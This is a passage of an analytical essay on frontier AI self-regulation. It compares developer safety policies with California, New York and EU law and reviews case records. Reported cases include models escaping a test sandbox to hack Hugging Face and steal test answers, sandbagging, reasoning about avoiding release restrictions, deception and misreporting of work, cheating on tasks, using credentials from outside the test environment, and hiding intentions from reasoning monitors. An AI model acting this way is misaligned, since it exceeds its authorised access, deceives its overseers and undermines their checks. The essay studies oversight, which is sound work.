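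Outsiders often test the models. Help Net Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, the consultancy Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities, all tested Anthropic's November model before its release. The company considers their findings but makes the final decision itself.

An outsider must review one of Anthropic's regular risk reports only if the report covers a model that has crossed a threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic determines whether each condition holds, so the requirement for outside review itself depends on self-assessment. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms,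 but they cannot stop a release.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. These are useful checks because colleagues may have seen the real test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is an unusual second opinion because Claude is the company's own product.

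Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve and found that all covered accountability and how the company would update the policy. Eight described conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's policy states that, in the long term, third parties rather than developers themselves should determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

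### The company can move its own threshold

Unlike the heater manufacturer, an AI developer can change the limit its product must meet. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

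The largest change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but the company itself judges whether it has that evidence.

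One way to cross the threshold for automating AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Whether a developer has crossed it can depend on how the developer defines doubling. Suppose AI normally improves ninefold in a year. Anthropic counts a doubling as two years' progress in one, which would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the improvement to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, since 3 × 3 is 9. Anthropic made clear in July 2026 that this would not count, because the overall pace has not risen.

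The company's reasoning is sensible, because it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration rather than a steady pace. It also admitted that the threshold had proven difficult to define. But the company wrote and then revised this definition itself, and it would face heavier duties if its model crossed the threshold.

Smaller changes to a developer's own rules can also look convenient for the developer. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It disclosed the delay and extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, where previously it had excluded only those working for a foreign state.

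A policy that never changed would be worse, since the first version was written when models were far weaker. Some revisions have also tightened the rules, such as the one that lets the trust demand an outside review. AI developers have only half of Braithwaite's hybrid, since they write their own rules without needing a government agency's approval.

### California and New York make the policies binding

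Until 2026, these frameworks were voluntary in the United States. California's SB 53 (2025; text in the AGORA database of AI laws) now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The framework must describe how the developer deals with ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It leaves the developer to set the thresholds for identifying when a model could pose such a risk. The developer does not have to hire an outside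 assessor, but it must describe its approach to using them and disclose how far any were involved.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer may leave out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it has removed and keep the full version for five years. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

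The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, though they can specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, as are the reports of serious incidents, which developers must send to the office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming anyone.

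Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. In the heater example, the exemption would protect the engineers who misplaced the sensor if they had been reasonably careful, but not whoever typed in a false reading. A late amendment added the exemption, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Other amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

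California's attorney general can seek $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The penalty will therefore deter very little by itself, though a developer found to have lied about a catastrophic risk would also lose customers and staff.

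Because the law obliges developers to follow whatever they publish, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Some now have separate documents for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the requirements in California and the EU, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a legal document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its better-known policy voluntary. A regulator would presumably hold each company to its legal document first, so people who read only the other document may misjudge what the developer must do.

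Developers also partly decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, since outsiders usually don't know how much computing power they used. Legislators anticipated this problem and told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, preferring definitions that outsiders can verify.

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is very similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. It calls for a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles nearly the same ten subjects. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports, and the developers will share its costs. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas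 in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself.

The deadline for reporting incidents is also stricter, at 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that a serious incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, only the company's own determination starts the clock. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and members of the public cannot sue under the act.

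MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act required independent audits, but the final version does not. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

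An audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but that review covers procedures, not whether the conclusions were right. An auditor with the same brief could confirm that the right people had signed the CB-2 decision after the right meetings. Somebody would have to examine the evidence again, and perhaps test the model, to learn whether the decision was correct.

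### The EU can overrule the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with a specific use, such as sorting job applications.

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether it is.

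Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they do so by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements.

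Under the code, the developer still defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. But it must give the Commission's AI Office its framework and, normally before release, a report on the model with its reasons for going ahead. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer cannot find anyone suitable. It must make a first report on the most urgent kinds of incident within two days.

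The public gets less information than it does in California. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full documents are mainly for officials, like the technical file for a toy.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on what its officials read. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. These powers come from the act, so they also apply to developers that have not signed the code.

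### A listed system that its maker says is not high-risk

The act's rules for specific uses follow the CE marking system. An annex lists uses in eight areas where AI can seriously harm people's safety or rights, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Systems for these uses generally count as high-risk, and their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

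In seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses conformity itself, through a procedure called internal control that is much like Module A. It may use this procedure whether or not a harmonised standard exists. The same is true of mains-voltage equipment but not of toys. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied the relevant standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual procedure.

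A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though the annex covers that use, but only if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human decision. Such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market and to show it to national authorities if they ask.

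Suppose a company sells software to recruiters. One program rearranges every CV into the same layout, which the company can reasonably consider a narrow procedural task. A second program scores applicants on how likely they are to stay in the job, which is profiling and therefore high-risk. A third highlights "relevant experience" in each CV and leaves the decision to the recruiter. The company might call this a preparatory task, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may read only the highlighted parts. An outsider would want to see how recruiters use the program before agreeing with the company.

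The authorities can investigate if they suspect that a provider has misclassified its system. They can make the provider comply, and fine it if it chose the wrong category to avoid the rules. They can only do this if they know the system exists, so the act requires the provider to register it in an EU database, with a brief summary of the reasons for its classification. Most of the database will be public.

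In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty to save companies work. Providers would still have had to document their reasons, but there would have been no public record of the decision, just as there is none when an American company decides that a threat is immaterial. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty in the deal they reached in May 2026. They postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards were late. Nobody knows yet how often providers will use Article 6(4) or how often their assessments will be correct.

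The table compares the main rules. It leaves out Illinois, whose distinctive feature is the annual audit.

| Rules | What the developer decides | What the public sees | What only authorities see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds, tests and release | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
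| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk, under the code | Risk tiers, and the first decision on release | Summaries, where necessary | Framework, model report, incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, most listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Whether the system complies, and whether it is high-risk | CE mark and most database entries | Technical file, full reasons for an exemption | 3% of turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |

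### Bills that would give Washington the decision

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

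The proposals differ in how much the developer would still decide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the plainest form of independent determination. This resembles the merit review that Congress rejected for company shares in 1933. The reasons for rejecting merit review apply less well to AI models, because a bad investment mainly hurts the person who chose to buy it, while a dangerous model could hurt people who have never used it.

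Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but the developer would know less in advance about what it had to prove.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could watch the tests, whereas readers of a system card see only the results the company reports. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

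## Have AI developers' published judgements held up?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each treated a model as dangerous before they were sure it was, and OpenAI has shelved one that failed its tests. But critics have accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules. Outside reviewers agreed with three of Anthropic's conclusions, although they found some of the evidence weak. There are too few of these judgements to calculate an error rate, and for most of them nobody knows the right answer.

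### Stricter safeguards, just in case

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if a model had crossed that capability threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out that capability for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the protections.

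This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to act because it was unsure. By contrast, an American company that is unsure whether a threat is material can usually say nothing.

The precaution had drawbacks. Anthropic added software filters that look for weapons-related requests, and admitted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests. It also listed more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic had begun this work before it needed to, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and it kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

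One objection is that Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet that same month by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Applying the standard was cautious, but the company had also chosen what the standard required.

Nobody can say whether the precaution was necessary. If no one used Opus 4 to build a weapon, that could be because the filters worked or because the model was never capable enough.

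### Reports that came late or not at all

In 2025 critics also complained about missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish its model card, a short safety report, until about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

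Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Their replies were self-assessments too, since each company decided that its promise did not cover its release. GPT-4.1 was weaker than the company's best models, so OpenAI's answer was reasonable. Google's is harder to accept, because the public was already using the "experimental" model.

### Did OpenAI skip a safeguard?

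OpenAI also took a precaution in February 2026, when it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached "High", the lower of its two cybersecurity thresholds, because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to reach the company's marks on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI pointed out that the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected real one, so these results did not prove that the model had reached High. An outside security company, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, so OpenAI may have been overcautious.

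OpenAI's framework called for special protections against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

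OpenAI replied that a model needed these protections only if it combined High cybersecurity ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, did not find the wording ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

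Even on OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depended on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the simulated attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", although a model can improve without reaching the level that would require the safeguards.

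OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short of High.

The missing protections might have been useful. The safety lab Apollo Research tested the model before release and found low rates of deception. But the model sometimes deliberately did badly on science questions, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. When Apollo told it to sabotage another AI model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

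California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the allegation is true. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating. A court could decide what the framework required, but would find it much harder to determine how autonomous the model was. OpenAI will probably have replaced the model long before any judgment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

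In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The culprits included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newly released, and a more capable model that was not yet public. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills and had weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*

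Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. In an August letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. This mistake about a safeguard is the clearest in the record, and OpenAI discovered it only because the safeguard failed.

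Outsiders then asked whether the models had crossed "Critical", the higher threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Calvin thought the models appeared to qualify, as did Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. But Johnston also told Nolan that the phrase about severity levels left room for doubt, because the flaws used in the attack might not have been serious enough.

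OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models as High. It did not name the unreleased model or explain why the attack fell short of Critical. It has since deactivated that model, so outsiders may never be able to check.

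Johnston also saw the attack as support for his February complaint, since the models had worked on their own for days. But these models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged that model. The attack shows how quickly a model without long-range autonomy can be followed by one that has it.

### From "cannot rule out" to "sufficient"

The August announcement was mainly about Astra, a new model that had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

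OpenAI's framework calls for the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, and four days later announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether the smaller-scale work was "development", and on when OpenAI should have concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI still lost time that it could have spent on a competitive product.

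OpenAI published more evidence than usual for its conclusion. In one test, it gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of cases, and Astra in none. In another test, attackers tried to trick the models into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defences against the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse, but it did not say how many failures would have been too many.

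OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but the attack happened during internal testing, where those safeguards were not fully in place. By the time OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, it required new models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before staff could use them.

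Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to need one. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differ, but readers of their announcements could not compare the two.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

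In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was better in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard.

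This is the best evidence that a developer's own process can produce an answer the company does not want. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful. But outsiders know little about how close the decision was. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not name the evaluations. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because an agent that misreports its work is a bad product. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

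That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour from it as low. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Anthropic also noted that the model often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rating is only weeks old, so there is still little experience from which to judge whether it was right.

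### When an outsider reads the unpublished version

The research organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic still makes the determination, but an outsider can see some of the evidence behind it and publish an opinion. The first two reviews in the table concern the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe.

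| What METR reviewed | Its view of the conclusion | Main criticism | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Agreed that the risk was very low | The model might hide bad intentions without writing about them in its reasoning | Significant issues fell from six to three |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Weak evidence about both the model's intentions and its abilities | METR removed two significant and six minor issues |
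| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to correct a claim about a staff survey |

METR staff read the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which Anthropic monitors for signs of trouble. A model that is punished in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them without writing them down.

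Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This seems to have been an honest mistake, but it is the strongest argument in the record for outside review because a reader of the published report could not have found it.

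The review still relied heavily on trust. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a trial on which no decision under its policy depended, so little was at stake. Anthropic largely agreed with the criticisms.

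The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. METR argued that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 could have missed bad behaviour, partly because the model might recognise a test. METR itself found that the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although it warned that the comparison was not rigorous. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks, and therefore its danger. The error left METR slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere.

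METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities came mostly from a survey of 16 employees. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the same survey was central to the section on whether the model could automate research. Anthropic asked the employees whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would therefore have given the same answer.

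Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to discuss their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this report inaccurate because it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people who gave unwelcome answers can bias a survey even when everyone involved is honest.

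METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draw on when it decided to release the model. The conclusion seems to have been right, but the same method could easily lead to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

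METR published reviews of both the original and the revised versions of Anthropic's reports and listed the criticisms it had dropped, so readers can see what METR contributed. This is an advantage over the auditor's opinion on an American company's financial controls, which seldom shows who found which problems.

But Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews. It did not, and it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so readers might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. A separate project covering several companies had a different weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, and that METR had not designed the trial to provide "robust accountability".

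### What the scorecards measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by academics at Stanford University, grades many developers at once on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about matters such as training data, risks and how people use their models. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM does not build the most capable models, so its high score is little evidence of how well anyone judges the most dangerous ones.

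The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies graded got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. These grades involve more judgement than a count of disclosures, but the panel works mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

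*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that had excellent security but never described it would have scored zero on that measure.

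All three measures mostly reward disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company's conclusions are correct. A developer that publishes 200 pages of tests and wrongly concludes that its model is safe will score higher than one that publishes nothing and is right about its own model. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage openness, because others can't correct a mistake until they can see it.

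### People who left

Employees can see evidence that no index covers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

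Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because few people know more about how OpenAI turned its test results into published conclusions. Employees have also been better than the SEC or auditors at exposing corporate fraud. But outsiders cannot tell from the general charge of a "broken" culture which conclusion, if any, was wrong. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model days earlier supports its reply, though a company with a poor system can still get one decision right.

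### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

AI developers have published perhaps a few dozen important determinations, and outsiders have examined only a handful closely, whereas Norway's environmental agency could compare hundreds of importers. With so few cases, even a perfect record would prove little. If a developer got all ten of its determinations right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% by the usual statistical standard, because a developer that is wrong 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

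It is also often unclear what would make a developer's judgement correct. An inspector can check a heater's temperature with a new sensor. By contrast, the critics who compared the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's definition of Critical thought it appeared to qualify, but one conceded that the wording was open to dispute, and OpenAI did not answer a reporter's questions about it.

The absence of a disaster doesn't show that developers' judgements were correct either. Suppose a developer wrongly declares ten models safe, and each mistake has a 2% chance of causing visible harm. There is an 82% chance that none of them does, in which case the developer's record will look perfect.

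Better access for outside reviewers would help with some of this. METR found the mistake about training pressure by asking for details that Anthropic had not published, which it could do only because Anthropic had invited it to conduct a review. There is no comparable public review of OpenAI's decision that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so readers have only the company's claim and its critics' suspicions to judge by.

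## Could self-determination by AI developers be enough?

Self-determination by AI developers is probably not yet enough for the gravest risks. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the five conditions for honest self-assessment, and California's maximum fine is tiny compared with what a large developer could earn by releasing a model a month earlier. Random re-testing and fines based on revenue would help, and might make self-assessment good enough where a company can correct its mistakes. The case for letting someone outside the company decide is much stronger where a single mistake could kill thousands of people.

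### A clear rule that somebody else wrote

AI developers write their own thresholds, so they fail half of this condition. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives the best defence of this arrangement. Methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards could soon require the wrong tests. A developer can update its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

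That is a good reason to let the rules change quickly, but it doesn't follow that the developer should change them. A standards body or an agency could revise a list of tests every six months.

The thresholds are also vague. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that standards for outside assessment were still at an early stage and that most assessments took place under confidential contracts, each with its own terms. Developers set pass marks for some individual tests, but there is no agreed rule for deciding from the combined results whether a model is too dangerous.

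An outside official deciding whether a model could replace one of a few hundred world-leading biologists would have no clearer threshold than Anthropic had. She would have less reason to resolve her doubts in the company's favour, but she would still be relying on opinion. Clearer thresholds are therefore worth having whoever makes the decision.

### Errors that outsiders can find

Anyone with an account can test a public AI model, whereas testing a heater means buying one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in these models. They far outnumber any company's own testers and have more varied backgrounds, so they may notice problems the company has missed.

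But most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the model's filters block their questions about viruses, they learn that the filters work, but not what a thief could do with an unfiltered copy. They also can't test models that the company uses only internally. Some companies' terms of service prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it.

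Outsiders often can't repeat the developer's own tests either, because system cards tend to leave out details of the method. Sometimes this is for good reason, since a full account of a weapons test could help somebody build the weapon. But without those details, an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the company made a mistake or ran a different test. The company may also have changed the model since, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

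Models that can recognise a test weaken everyone's evidence, whoever runs it.

Outsiders can therefore find many faults in a public model's behaviour, but they cannot easily check the most important judgements, which are about what a model could do without its safeguards and about models the public never sees.

### Readers who can act

AI developers may have more attentive readers than British company boards do. Watchdog groups already compare system cards with safety frameworks closely enough to argue about single phrases. In the EU, some readers also have legal powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to send them. The requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A panel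 of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the unit has very few frontier developers to cover. If five companies each released six models a year, the staff could spend more than one person-year on each model, assuming they had nothing else to do. EU product inspectors have far less time for each manufacturer.

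It is less clear whether the Commission will use its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to act early, and one of them expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

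In California, a developer that follows its framework and reaches a wrong conclusion reasonably and in good faith probably hasn't broken any rule, and nobody in the state government has clear authority under SB 53 to overrule it.

### What would a month's delay cost?

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model has probably crossed a threshold, and the extra safeguards would take a month to build. If the developer hides the result and releases the model on time, it gains whatever the month's delay would have cost.

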